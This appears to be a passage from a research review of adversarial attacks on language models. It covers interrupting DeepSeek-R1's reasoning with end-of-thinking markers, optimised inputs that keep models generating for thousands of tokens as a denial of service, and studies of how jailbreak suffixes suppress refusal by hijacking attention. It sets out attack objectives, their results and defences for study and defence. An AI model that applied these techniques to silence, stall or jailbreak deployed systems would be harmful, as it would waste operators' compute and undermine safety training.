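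These rates probably overstate the risk to an application, where the text would accompany a user's question. Cui and colleagues left the question out, arguing that the much longer reasoning would dominate it, but a later experiment casts doubt on this. In *Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models*, Cui and Zuo (2025) shortened one prompt by hand to 723 tokens. It reliably caused the fault on its own, but not when they put an ordinary question before it.

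#### The first explanation

The April paper offers an explanation that it labels speculation. DeepSeek's interface lets a developer supply the start of the model's response, which the model then continues. When the researchers put the old reasoning there instead of in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 often wrote more reasoning, then an end-of-thinking marker, then a normal answer.

From this they inferred that the old reasoning makes the marker likely, and that in the faulty cases the marker comes too early. The model would then skip its reasoning and write the answer at once. The system would wrongly treat this answer as reasoning and, because nothing followed it, return an empty answer field.

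The position of the supplied text mattered a lot. DeepSeek-R1 gave an empty answer in every addition and subtraction trial when the old reasoning was in both the prompt and the opening of the response. It generally answered normally when the reasoning was in the prompt and the response opened with a single space instead. The explanation doesn't account for the effect of the space.

#### The revised explanation

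In May 2025, Cui and Zuo tested this account and concluded that the model omits the end-of-thinking marker rather than producing it too early. Their most direct evidence comes from reasoning that had ended without an answer. When they gave DeepSeek-R1 this reasoning as the start of a response, it added nothing, but it wrote a coherent final answer once they appended the marker.

This intervention changes only the marker and restores the answer, which implies that DeepSeek-R1 had finished reasoning but ended its whole response where it should have ended only its thinking. The resubmitted reasoning apparently makes the end-of-response token more likely than the end-of-thinking token at that point. This may be partly because the model copies the pattern in the prompt, where the old reasoning stops without an end-of-thinking marker, but nobody has tested this.

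A second experiment deliberately produced an early marker. The reasoning field ended there, and the rest of the reasoning appeared in the answer field. The original fault differs in that it leaves the answer field empty.

Cui and Zuo also limited the length of the final answer and found that the reasoning stayed about as long as before. They take this as proof that the text in the reasoning field is not a misplaced answer. This argument is weaker than the other two, because a system that mislabeled an answer as reasoning might not apply the answer's length limit to it.

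The revised explanation fits the evidence better, but it is based on a few illustrated examples, and Cui and Zuo don't say how often adding the marker restored the answer. They used hosted services and did not measure the probabilities of the two control tokens. DeepSeek-R1's weights are public, so someone with enough computing power could compare these probabilities at the end of the reasoning, with and without the old reasoning in the prompt.

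#### Reasoning that spills into the answer

Cui and Zuo's attack added 109 tokens of text to ordinary questions, which led DeepSeek-R1 to write the marker near the start of its reasoning. They tested 50 questions from each of three collections on DeepSeek's own service and on Volcano Engine, another company's platform. Under the most favourable settings, an average of 96.33% of final answers did not contain the correct solution. In most cases, the reasoning field held fewer than 50 tokens.

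Under this attack, the model continues its interrupted reasoning in text that the service labels as the answer, so it doesn't necessarily reason less. The added text also poses a vague, difficult question to keep the model reasoning until it reaches the answer's length limit. That question might distract the model from the user's problem even without the marker, and Cui and Zuo report no comparison that separates the question's effect from the marker's.

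The marker that works on DeepSeek's official service had no effect on Volcano Engine or Tencent's Yuanbao, which respond to a different marker. According to DeepSeek's published tokenizer code, the official marker consists of 11 tokens rather than a single control token. Only its first appearance splits the output, and later ones show up as plain text in the answer. The service's software may search the output for the marker's text and split it at the first match, which would explain this behavior. If so, part of the weakness is in the software rather than the model.

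#### Newer models

No one appears to have published a retest of the thinking-stopped fault on a newer model, so it is unknown whether current reasoning models have it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (September 2025) concludes that reasoning models are not robust to inputs that manipulate the length of their thinking, but for this fault it relies on the earlier work on DeepSeek-R1.

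The evidence for DeepSeek-R1 also comes mostly from one source, because Yu Cui is the first author of all three papers. The April paper cites one related observation by other researchers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes became incoherent when it had to find facts in a very long text, and stopped before finishing its reasoning. Those researchers were not resubmitting the model's own reasoning, so their observation may have a different cause.

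## Can an input keep a model from stopping?

Inputs can also make the end token less likely, so that a model keeps writing long after it should have finished. Researchers have studied this more than silencing or truncation, partly because whoever runs the model pays for every token it generates. A few very long responses can also slow down everyone else's requests.

### One large shift or many small ones

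Making a model return an empty response takes one large shift at the first step, while making it run too long takes a smaller shift at every step. For example, Alpaca's log-odds of ending its turn at once would have to rise by about 11 before half of its responses were empty. Now suppose a model has a constant stopping probability of h = 0.005 at each step, so its responses average 200 tokens. If an input lowers h to 0.0005, a drop of only 2.3 in the log-odds, the average rises to 2,000 tokens, and the share of responses still running after 2,000 tokens rises from about 1 in 23,000 to 37%.

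The shift has to last, which is difficult because a real model's stopping probability rises steeply when an answer is complete. Suppose the input holds this probability, h, at 0.0005 at every step except step 200, where the answer is complete and h is 0.9. The average length is then about 370 tokens instead of 2,000, because nine in ten of the responses that reach step 200 end there. An attacker therefore has to make the end token unlikely even at natural endings, or keep the model from reaching one.

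### Lowering the end token's probability at every step

The most direct objective is the average stopping probability over a response of N tokens:

loss = (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_N) / N

As with truncation, these probabilities depend on words the model has yet to write. Miao and colleagues argue that random sampling makes the search unstable because the number of possible responses to the same input grows exponentially with length. One unusual token can make the response diverge from the text on which the search lowered the end token's probability.

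Results on chat models support this criticism. In *LoopLLM*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier suppression attack called Engorgio on 12 chat-tuned open-weight models, using 100 ordinary instructions. They counted an attack on an instruction as successful if at least 3 of 16 sampled responses reached the length limit. Engorgio succeeded on 1% to 10% of instructions, depending on the model. Without an attack, 0% to 4% of instructions met the same threshold.

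It did much better at text completion, the task its developers designed it for. It succeeded on 74% of inputs for LLaMA-2-7b-chat and 82% for GLM4-9B, although ordinary inputs also reached the limit 26% and 54% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results in chat to the suffix having less influence over the end token as the response grows. They were testing a competitor to their own method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

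#### Weighting by linguistic context

Suppression has worked better through images. Fu and colleagues slightly altered the pixels of photographs to prolong the descriptions that image-reading models wrote. They used their measurements of stopping probability by part of speech to give each step a weight:

loss = (w_1·h_1 + w_2·h_2 + … + w_N·h_N) / N

The weight w_t is high if the preceding token belongs to a category that the model often stops after, such as punctuation, so the search concentrates on places where the description might end.

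With a limit of 1,024 tokens, suppression with equal weights raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average output from 68 tokens per photograph to 844. Linguistic weights raised it to 927, so the weighting helps, but plain suppression accounts for most of the increase.

Fu and colleagues added a second loss that encourages repetition. They had noticed that the hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the network, were smaller and more uniform when the output was repetitive, so the loss shrinks them. The model produced 562 tokens with this loss alone and 964 when it was combined with the weighted suppression. When they added momentum, which smooths the steps of the search, every response reached the limit. Random noise of the same strength barely changed the length.

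On three other models, the full attack also raised the average output length from between 76 and 89 tokens to between 554 and 1,002. These experiments used greedy decoding, which removes the randomness that Miao and colleagues blame for the instability. Pixels, like sound, are easier to optimise than tokens. The results therefore don't show that the same weighting would make suppression work for text suffixes.

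### Targeting a repeated phrase

A model that keeps repeating itself may never reach a natural ending. Geiping and colleagues optimised a 64-token input to make LLaMA-2-7b-chat repeat a two-word greeting 24 times. The average response length rose from 128 to 6,019 tokens with random sampling, and to 14,613 with greedy decoding. Without the attack, the longest of 50 responses had 178 tokens. They describe repetition as the most effective objective for prolonging output, but don't report figures for suppression.

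Once the repeated greeting had taken the model out of the chat format, it switched to gibberish that didn't end. Length may also have contributed. LLaMA-2 is designed to handle at most 4,096 tokens at once, a limit called its context window, and beyond it the model has little basis for predicting either sensible text or the end of a turn.

A loop can also sustain itself, because every repetition makes the next one more predictable. If the model gives the next token of a loop a probability of 99.99%, the end token has a probability of at most 0.01%, and at that rate the response would continue for another 10,000 tokens on average. The search can therefore produce a very long response without targeting the end token.

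Li and colleagues found that repetition in the user's message alone did not start such a loop in chat-tuned models. A few repetitions in the model's own response did. Their loss therefore rewards the model for producing the tokens of a chosen phrase:

loss = −(log s_1 + log s_2 + … + log s_N) / N

Here s_t is the combined probability of all the phrase's tokens at step t. The loop can begin anywhere and the tokens can come in any order, whereas Geiping and colleagues' target fixes every token from the start of the response.

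Across the same 12 models, the attack succeeded on 46% to 100% of instructions with a single repeated symbol and on 24% to 96% with a phrase of five symbols. It raised LLaMA-2-7b-chat's average response length from 309 to 1,930 tokens, close to the limit of 2,048, while Engorgio raised it to only 507. The success rates alone would overstate the effect, since the attack counts as successful even if 13 of an instruction's 16 responses end normally.

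### Targeting a short opening

Chatter Attack tries to influence a long response through its first few words. It searches for an input that makes a reasoning model output a short phrase saying it will complicate the problem, which is meant to start a long chain of reconsideration. Targeting this phrase avoids having to predict thousands of later tokens.

The phrase also has to be natural enough for the model to produce. Miao and colleagues compared eight candidates by perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token. Their chosen phrase scored lowest, at 82, and the others ranged from 98 to 331. They conclude that sceptical phrases suit the model best, but a candidate about thinking again and again scored 229, so the comparison supports their chosen phrase more than it supports sceptical phrases in general.

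The attack minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- **Initial doubt** is the negative log-probability of the opening phrase.
- **Inference attention** falls as the model draws more on that phrase after words such as "wait" or "however". Failed attacks had shown less attention to the phrase late in the response.
- **Global entropy** falls as the model spreads its probability over more tokens at each step.

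The log of the stopping probability equals the end token's centred advantage minus the entropy. A loop lowers entropy, which on its own would make stopping more likely, so to keep the model from stopping, it must lower the end token's advantage by more than it lowers entropy. Chatter Attack is designed to lower the advantage and raise the entropy.

Miao and colleagues used GCG to optimise a 20-token prefix over 3,000 steps and tested it on three reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b, QwQ-32b from the Qwen family, and R1-7b, a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the average response length in tokens on 100 school mathematics problems from GSM-8K. Responses were limited to 16,384 tokens.

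| Model | No attack | Suppression (Engorgio) | Repeated phrase | Written request for exhaustive reasoning | Chatter Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7b | 424 | 569 | 1,159 | 884 | 13,346 |
| QwQ-32b | 991 | 1,450 | 829 | 2,634 | 3,298 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 253 | 850 | 364 | 1,055 | 1,980 |

The largest increase in the experiments is 31.5-fold, for R1-7b. The increase is 7.8-fold for gpt-oss-20b and 3.3-fold for QwQ-32b. On MATH-500, a harder collection, it is 7.5-fold for R1-7b and 1.8-fold for QwQ-32b. For QwQ-32b, a plain written request for exhaustive reasoning produces most of the increase that optimisation does, so the case for optimisation is much stronger for R1-7b.

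The repeated phrase did poorly on these models and even shortened QwQ-32b's responses. This is consistent with the results on LLaMA-2 and the LoopLLM models, which were ordinary chat models. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their attack is less effective on models without explicit reasoning. No single objective has proved best for both kinds of model.

#### What lengthens the response

The short opening has the largest effect. With only the initial-doubt loss, R1-7b wrote 8,088 tokens on average. The average rose to 9,282 with the attention loss added, 9,546 with the entropy loss added instead, and 13,346 with all three. Halving the weight of the attention loss reduced the length to 7,323, so the result depends heavily on how the losses are balanced.

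Sampling still interferes with the attack, although the target is short. Outputs averaged 14,984 tokens at a temperature of 0.2 but only 8,356 at 1.0. Miao and colleagues suggest that greater randomness occasionally stops the model from expressing self-doubt. Geiping and colleagues' much longer result with greedy decoding fits this explanation.

It is less clear that self-doubt is the right description. In the example that Miao and colleagues print, the question is about a babysitter's pay, but R1-7b treats the meaningless words of the prefix as the name of a cipher and tries to work out how it operates, in a response that runs to the limit. The model seems confused about what the question is rather than doubtful about its answer. However, meaningless text alone is probably not enough to produce such a long response, because a 3,000-step random search for prefixes that lengthen the output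 reached only 475 tokens. A control with random tokens in place of the prefix would test directly whether meaningless text is enough.

### The expected-length theorem

Miao and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, reducing the three losses raises a lower bound on the expected length:

log E[N] ≥ −(initial-doubt loss + β × attention loss + λ × entropy loss) − C

N is the response length up to the limit, and β, λ and C are constants. The proof starts from the minimum expected length given earlier, which depends on a ceiling on the stopping probability after the opening phrase. It needs four assumptions:

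1. The search evaluates its losses on responses sampled in the same way as those the attack will produce.
2. The end token's centred advantage falls approximately in proportion to the attention on the opening phrase, at the same rate in every context.
3. The averages of attention and entropy overestimate the model's tendency to continue by no more than a fixed amount, in every unfinished response it could reach after the opening.
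4. The resulting ceiling on the stopping probability is not so low that the length limit, instead of the end token, determines the bound.

The paper reports no measurement of the rate in the second assumption or the error in the third. Its evidence for the link to attention is the difference between successful and failed attacks on R1-7b. This correlation doesn't show how attention changes the end token's advantage.

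The third assumption is doubtful because the ceiling depends on the single step with the highest stopping probability, and averages are weak evidence about that step. If the stopping probability reaches 0.9 at one step of one possible response, the theorem guarantees an expected length of only about half a token, even if the model always produces the opening phrase. Such steps probably exist, since R1-7b still solved 70.4% of the GSM-8K problems under attack and presumably finished many of those answers. The theorem gives a reason for choosing these losses, but it doesn't predict the response lengths in the experiments.

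### Searching with outputs alone

Without using gradients or probabilities, attackers can also search for prompts that prolong responses. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, December 2025) presents a benchmark for attackers who know a model's tokenizer but otherwise see only its output. Its two main measures are the over-generation factor, which is the number of generated tokens divided by the model's context window, and the stall rate, which is the share of responses that reach the length limit without an end token.

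The factor is relative to each model's context window, so responses of the same length can score differently. A response of 4,096 tokens scores 1 on LLaMA-2 but 2 on Pythia, an open base model whose context window is half as large.

The simpler of the two attackers, EOGen, evolves prompts of three to seven English word tokens. It keeps the better half of each generation, recombines them and randomly replaces some of the words. A prompt's score is

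score = L − 2ℓ − 5 × (B − i),

where L is the response length, ℓ the prompt length, B the limit and i the position of the end token. The last term applies only if the response contains an end token, and it makes early endings very costly.

On Phi-3-mini, a small chat-tuned model from 2024, 52.1% of responses to EOGen's prompts were at least as long as the context window, compared with 13.9% for random short prompts. EOGen had little or no advantage on the other two models, with 17.4% versus 14.0% on the LLaMA-2-7B base model and 13.3% versus 16.3% on a DeepSeek-Coder base model. Manu and colleagues state that EOGen did better than all the comparison prompts on every model, but these figures don't support that.

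The other attacker, RL-GOAL, is a small network that learns by trial and error to write prefixes of up to 64 tokens. Manu and colleagues trained it against LLaMA-2-7B, then ran it 1,000 times on each of four models, with a limit of 16,384 tokens.

| Model | Average length, no prefix | Average length, RL-GOAL | Stall rate, no prefix | Stall rate, RL-GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B (base) | 1,477 | 8,342 | 0.2% | 28.7% |
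| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 369 | 2,055 | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini (chat) | 2,687 | 11,061 | 2.3% | 46.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B (base) | 1,671 | 3,113 | 1.8% | 0.3% |

The effect on LLaMA-2-13B-chat is large as a ratio, but none of its responses reached the limit. Phi-3-mini's high stall rate suggests that chat tuning doesn't always protect a model. However, the benchmark uses the models as text completers, and its description doesn't mention a chat template. A missing template could also explain why Phi-3-mini's responses are long even without a prefix. The comparison for RL-GOAL lacks random prefixes of the same length, so it doesn't separate what the network learned from the effect of adding unusual text.

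### Defences against Chatter Attack

Asking the model to be brief reduces the harm but doesn't remove it. Miao and colleagues tested two prompts that request concise reasoning and one system that monitors the output. On GSM-8K, the best of these reduced R1-7b's average length under attack from 13,346 to 5,088 tokens, still 12 times normal. Accuracy fell from 70.4% to 34.6%.

They also simulated a service running R1-7b in which one request in ten was an attack. The attacks used a version of Chatter Attack that needs no gradients. It builds a statistical model of how the loss varies between prefixes and uses it to choose which prefix to try next. It still needs token probabilities, which many hosted services don't provide, to calculate the loss. The table shows how many requests the server was processing at once.

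| Condition | Requests running at once |
|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 |
| Attack without a defence | 17.4 |
| Limit of 8,192 tokens per response | 6.2 |
| A second model that flags excessive reasoning | 6.2 |
| Detection of repeated text | 9.1 |
| Filter for improbable input | 11.0 |
| Rate limit per user | 16.4 |
| Early termination by the server | 26.0 |

Rate limits did little because the attack relies on a few requests that each use a lot of compute. The second model missed up to 65.6% of the attacks because long but pointless reasoning resembles legitimate reasoning.

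Some of the differences are hard to interpret. The repetition detector flagged only 10 responses and led to three account bans, yet the load fell by almost half. Early termination raised the load, and Miao and colleagues attribute this to new attack requests taking up the freed capacity. But requests arrived at a controlled rate, so ending some early should have left fewer running. The table gives one value per defence without a margin of error, so variation between runs may explain part of these results.

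### Length caps

A length cap limits the damage because the software stops generation whatever probability the model gives the end token. Geiping and colleagues note that the implementation they attacked should have had a stricter cap. Fu and colleagues tested limits of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and each time the altered images made Qwen2.5-VL-3B generate almost as many tokens as the limit allowed. The output was about four times as long as an ordinary description at the 256-token limit and about 30 times as long at 2,048.

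Controls on repetition did not have the same effect. When Fu and colleagues banned the model from repeating any pair of tokens, the attack still reached the 1,024-token limit. The ban also made descriptions of unaltered images three times as long, perhaps because the model had to find roundabout wording.

In the earlier example, an input lowers h from 0.005 to 0.0005, which raises the average response length to 2,000 tokens. A cap of 1,000 tokens reduces that average to 787 and cuts off fewer than 1% of ordinary responses. A cap of 400 tokens reduces it to 363 but cuts off 13% of ordinary responses.

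Choosing an output limit is harder for reasoning models because their normal response lengths vary so much. The simulated service's 8,192-token limit is 19 times R1-7b's average response length on GSM-8K, but only about twice the 3,956 tokens that QwQ-32b normally used on MathQA, another set of mathematics problems. A limit low enough to protect one service could therefore cut off legitimate reasoning in another.

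## Why do a few added tokens change the prediction so much?

Sixteen added tokens can make a model return an empty response, and twenty can keep it writing for thousands of tokens. Researchers have partly explained how such short strings gain so much influence, mostly by studying jailbreak suffixes, which make a model begin an answer instead of a refusal. In the models they traced, a successful suffix dominates attention at the last tokens of the chat template, where the model predicts the first token of its response, and the user's instruction loses most of its influence there. Searches found no study that traced a forced end token in the same way.

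### From the suffix to the first logits

In a transformer, the type of network behind current chat models, each layer updates every token's internal state, or hidden state, by adding two terms:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

The MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on each token separately. Only attention moves information between tokens, and it draws only on earlier ones. After the last layer, the network multiplies the final token's state by a fixed matrix to get the logits. In a chat prompt, that final token belongs to the template. A suffix in the user's message can therefore affect the first token of the response only through attention, either directly or through other template tokens.

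Attention can give a few tokens a large share of the influence. Each layer has several attention heads. Each head scores all the tokens up to the current one and uses softmax to turn the scores into weights that sum to one. Suppose a head gives 100 tokens equal scores, so that each has a weight of 1%. If one token's score rises by 5, its weight becomes 60%, and the other 99 tokens share the remaining 40%.

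The step from the state to the logits can amplify small changes. Leaving aside a rescaling step, a token's logit is the dot product of the final state and that token's row in the matrix. If a suffix changes the state by δ, the logit difference between the end token and some word w changes by

(u_end − u_w) · δ,

where u_end and u_w are the two rows. Suppose the state has 2,000 numbers, every entry of u_end − u_w is 0.5 or −0.5, and the suffix changes each number in the state by 0.01. If every change favours the end token, the logit difference rises by 10, which makes the end token about 22,000 times as likely relative to the word. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.2. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why an optimised suffix can do far more than a random one that disturbs the state just as much.

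### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found a pattern in the internal state that controls whether a model refuses. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the states at the template tokens over 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the same average for 128 harmless ones. The result is a direction in the space of possible states. They repeated this for every layer and template position and kept the direction that best controlled refusal in a separate test.

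If r is this direction, scaled to length 1, the researchers could remove it from a state x by computing

x′ = x − (r · x) r.

Removing the direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues then tested how a jailbreak suffix affects this direction in Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran each of 128 harmful instructions unchanged, with the same adversarial suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. They measured how closely the state at the last token of the prompt pointed in the refusal direction. The similarity was very high for the unchanged instructions and stayed high with random suffixes, but it fell sharply with the adversarial suffix, to about the level of 128 harmless instructions.

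The random suffixes make the result much more convincing. Any suffix lengthens the prompt and moves the instruction further from the final token, so a comparison with the plain instruction alone could not show whether the particular tokens mattered.

Arditi and colleagues also examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the harmful instruction. When the adversarial suffix was added, they attended to the suffix instead and contributed less to the refusal direction. The researchers note that they analyzed only one model and one suffix, and they do not present this as a full explanation.

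In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues had reported, by contrast, that adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's internal representation of harmfulness. Both results can be right if a model represents harm and refusal separately, because a suffix could then suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

*From Stories to Features* (2026) found similarly early changes. It compares the model's state at the last token before the response with and without a GCG suffix, using directions that stand for named concepts. Across models, the suffixes moved the state towards concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling requests written in cipher. R1-7b had likewise treated a Chatter Attack prefix as the name of a cipher. However, random tokens also look like a cipher, so attributing that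 shift to the optimisation would require a comparison with random suffixes.

### How a suffix dominates attention

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied many more suffixes and intervened on the attention itself. They worked mainly with Gemma2-2B, a chat model from 2024, and 1,200 GCG suffixes, each optimised for a single harmful instruction. Many of the suffixes are closely related, because they came from 300 searches from which the researchers also kept intermediate versions. They tested the suffixes on 741 instructions. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

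#### Blocking and copying attention

To find which connections matter, the researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and stopped one later group of tokens at a time from attending to the suffix. Nearly all the jailbreaks failed when the template tokens could not attend to the suffix. Blocking other connections, such as the one between the suffix and the opening words of the response, only occasionally made a jailbreak fail.

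The template tokens seem to affect more than whether the response begins with a word like "Sure". When Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote an affirmative opening into the response themselves, blocking the same connection still made more than 60% of the jailbreaks fail for most suffixes.

They also tested whether this connection is enough on its own. They formed 300 pairs of prompts with the same instruction, one with a suffix that worked and one with a suffix that failed. Copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one made most of the failed prompts work. Also copying the outputs at the first few response tokens helped only slightly more.

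#### Measuring dominance

The researchers also measured how much of the attention output comes from the suffix. Let a be the total attention output at the last template token in one layer, and let c be the part that comes from a given group of tokens. The group's dominance score is

dominance = (c · a) / (a · a).

The scores of all tokens sum to 1, but one group can score above 1 if the others contribute in the opposite direction. For example, if the suffix contributes (5, 1) and everything else contributes (−1, −1), the total is (4, 0), so the suffix scores 1.25 and the rest scores −0.25.

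Ben-Tov and colleagues used 30 harmful instructions to compare GCG suffixes with five other kinds of added text, including random words, an irrelevant fact, formatting requests and handwritten jailbreaks. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as the other texts. They also suppressed the instruction's contribution. In one example, the instruction's influence began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix dominated after layer 15.

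Suffixes that worked on more instructions also tended to be more dominant. The rank correlation was 0.55 across 350 suffixes at layer 20 of Gemma2-2B, and 0.62 across 100 suffixes at layer 21 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Both correlations are moderate, and using related suffixes probably makes them look more certain than they are. The pattern remained when the analysis included only prompts that the model had refused, so it isn't just a by-product of successful jailbreaks.

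#### Changing dominance

If dominance helps a suffix work on many instructions, increasing it should make suffixes more general. The researchers added a term to the search that rewarded attention from the template tokens to the suffix. On Gemma2-2B, the average share of instructions on which a suffix worked rose from 11% to 21%.

Reducing dominance had the opposite effect. At the template tokens, the researchers took the 1% of contributions from the user's message that had the highest attention weights and scaled them down to a tenth of their original size. This can be done without knowing where the suffix is, or whether there is one.

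| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy on a general knowledge test before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | 56.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | 67.3% | 66.7% |

The starting rates are equal because the researchers chose 60% of the test prompts from successful attacks, so these rates do not measure how vulnerable the models are. The drop is still strong evidence that the attacks depend on a few heavily weighted connections.

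*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a 2026 conference paper, supports this account across several models and attack methods. An attention sink is a token that attracts a disproportionate share of attention from later tokens. Common examples are punctuation marks and chat-template control tokens. The paper reports that tokens in adversarial suffixes often become sinks. Strengthening the sinks' influence raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it lowered success by up to 84%. The paper also connects the two lines of research by finding that the sinks' effect built up across layers and suppressed the refusal direction.

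### Which tokens in a suffix matter

A suffix's effect could come from one or two powerful tokens or from many in combination. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for individual tokens that suppress refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often link a feature to a concept by looking at the texts that activate it most.

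Yeo and colleagues distinguished features for particular kinds of harm from a small set of features involved in refusal across seven categories of harmful request. When they forced the harm features to negative values, the refusal features at the final template tokens fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Altering 100 times as many randomly chosen features lowered them by only 5% and 19%. The probability that the response would begin with "I", the usual start of a refusal, also fell much more when they altered the harm features than when they altered the random ones.

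The researchers then added suffixes to harmful instructions one token at a time. In one Gemma example, a word that framed the request as fiction caused a sudden, large drop in the refusal features. Once the word was present, suppressing the harm features had little further effect, which suggests that the word and the suppression act on the same process. Complete suffixes lowered the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In Llama, the tokens with the largest effects were harder to interpret.

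Yeo and colleagues used readable phrases for these suffixes because they found GCG ineffective on both models. Ben-Tov and colleagues had more success with GCG on the same two model families, but their average GCG suffix worked on only 11% of instructions for Gemma2-2B and 2% for Llama-3.1-8B. At those rates, a few GCG suffixes could easily all fail, which makes the difference between the two results less surprising.

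The effect of a GCG suffix seems to depend on most of its tokens. *Mask-GCG* (2025) describes a method that learns which tokens it can hide without weakening a jailbreak. The method classed about 83% of a typical suffix as high-impact and could shorten suffixes by only 7.5%, or one or two tokens in a suffix of 20. The texts that Zhao and colleagues edited to silence Vicuna were similarly fragile when words were missing.

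Adding tokens one at a time can also mislead about which ones matter. If two words work only as a pair, the whole drop appears when the second is added, although removing either would undo it. Deleting each token in turn from the complete suffix would test for this.

#### Rare tokens and code-like text

To look for an explanation, Geiping and colleagues counted the tokens in inputs they had optimised for jailbreaking and many other purposes. They found that some types of token appeared repeatedly.

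Many of the strings resembled programming code. Geiping and colleagues suggest that such text makes the model behave as if it were executing a program, where the rules of conversation no longer apply. Others contained fragments resembling the template's markers, or opened brackets that the model closed at the start of its response. Both features may cause the model to misidentify where the user's message ends and its own begins.

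The strings also contained words that are in LLaMA-2's vocabulary but probably rare in its training text, such as "springframework" and "WorldCat". Tokens like these can arise when developers build a tokenizer on unrepresentative data, such as web pages that repeat the same technical term. The model then gets little training on these tokens and may respond to them erratically. Similar tokens had caused bizarre behaviour in GPT-3.

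A token's frequency alone doesn't show that it contributes to the attack, because a search can keep a token that does little. Geiping and colleagues tested code-like text more directly by removing tokens such as brackets and programming keywords from the allowed vocabulary. Inputs designed to reveal a hidden system prompt then worked less often, but some still succeeded. They report no evidence that any of these strategies is necessary.

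Their silencing inputs support this conclusion. One consisted entirely of non-alphabetic tokens, so it contained no programming keywords or rare words, though code-like punctuation could still have contributed to its effect.

These explanations are compatible with the attention studies. Brackets or rare tokens might attract more attention than other tokens, which would explain why a search keeps choosing them. Measuring the dominance of individual tokens by type could test this.

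### End tokens in the prompt

An end token in the prompt can also change the model's internal state, even though the model only reads it. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attack Against Large Language Models through Silent Tokens* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compared 256 harmful prompts with harmless ones that differed in only a few words. In safety-trained versions of Llama-2 and Gemma, the internal states for the two kinds of prompt formed separate groups. Adding end tokens moved both groups towards the boundary between them, more clearly in Llama-2 than in Gemma. The researchers conclude that the models then represented the harmful prompts as less harmful.

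The evidence for the shift comes partly from plots that reduce thousands of dimensions to two, which can make states look closer than they are. Where the state is measured also matters, because the state at an added end token will differ from the state at an ordinary word regardless of how the model represents the request.

The models still answered these prompts, so an end token in the input did not make them produce one. This suggests that a silencing suffix needs to do more than imitate an end token.

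Yu and colleagues also found that the added end tokens received less attention than the tokens of a GCG suffix. If that is right, an input can shift the state without dominating attention. But their attention plot covers only one head in one layer, and according to research on attention sinks, chat control tokens are among those that typically attract a lot of attention.

### Does the same explanation apply to silencing?

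A suffix that silences the model by making its response empty can act only through the template tokens, because the only prediction that matters is the one at the last template token. Blocking all attention between the suffix and the template would therefore always remove the suffix's effect, so a useful experiment would have to block individual heads or layers. A jailbreak suffix can influence later response tokens directly, so Ben-Tov and colleagues learned something new when they found that the template tokens mattered most.

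Suppressing the refusal direction can't explain why the model ends its reply before writing anything. Geiping and colleagues tested their inputs on Alpaca instructions, most of which a model would answer anyway. Removing a tendency to refuse doesn't particularly raise the probability of the end token relative to an ordinary opening word.

Attention dominance is a more plausible shared cause. A suffix that outweighs the instruction in attention should work after many different instructions, as the silencing inputs did. But dominance measures only how much the suffix contributes to the attention output, and Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open which directions the suffix strengthens. A dominant suffix could produce an affirmative word, a refusal or an end token, depending on what it adds to the state.

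Silencing also has a simpler target than most attacks, since the model only has to produce a single end token. When Geiping and colleagues forced LLaMA-2 to write sequences of digits, longer sequences generally required more adversarial tokens. The short target may therefore partly explain why 16 tokens are enough to silence the model.

#### What is known about ordinary stopping

A silencing suffix might activate the process that normally ends a response. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) provides some evidence about this process by comparing otherwise identical networks trained with and without an end token. The networks trained to predict the token tracked the output's length in their internal states, while the others did not.

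*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) traces how a model writes a sentence of a requested length. Three attention heads in layer 18 read the length from the request. One is most active early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third near the end. Their combined output peaks just before the target length. The experiment covers only the end of a sentence, and a model may use other signals to end its turn, especially when nobody has specified a length.

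#### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could adapt the design Arditi and colleagues used to study refusal. They would need a set of harmless instructions, a model that normally answers them, and the correct chat template. At the last template token, they would compare the log-odds of the end token and the model's internal state across several conditions.

| Condition | What it measures |
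|---|---|
| Instruction alone | the model's normal tendency to stop at once |
| Instruction with a silencing suffix | the total shift |
| Instruction with a new random suffix of the same length | the effect of adding any tokens |
| Instruction with a suffix optimised for an ordinary opening word | effects common to optimised suffixes |
| Complete answer, just before the end token | the state in which the model normally stops |

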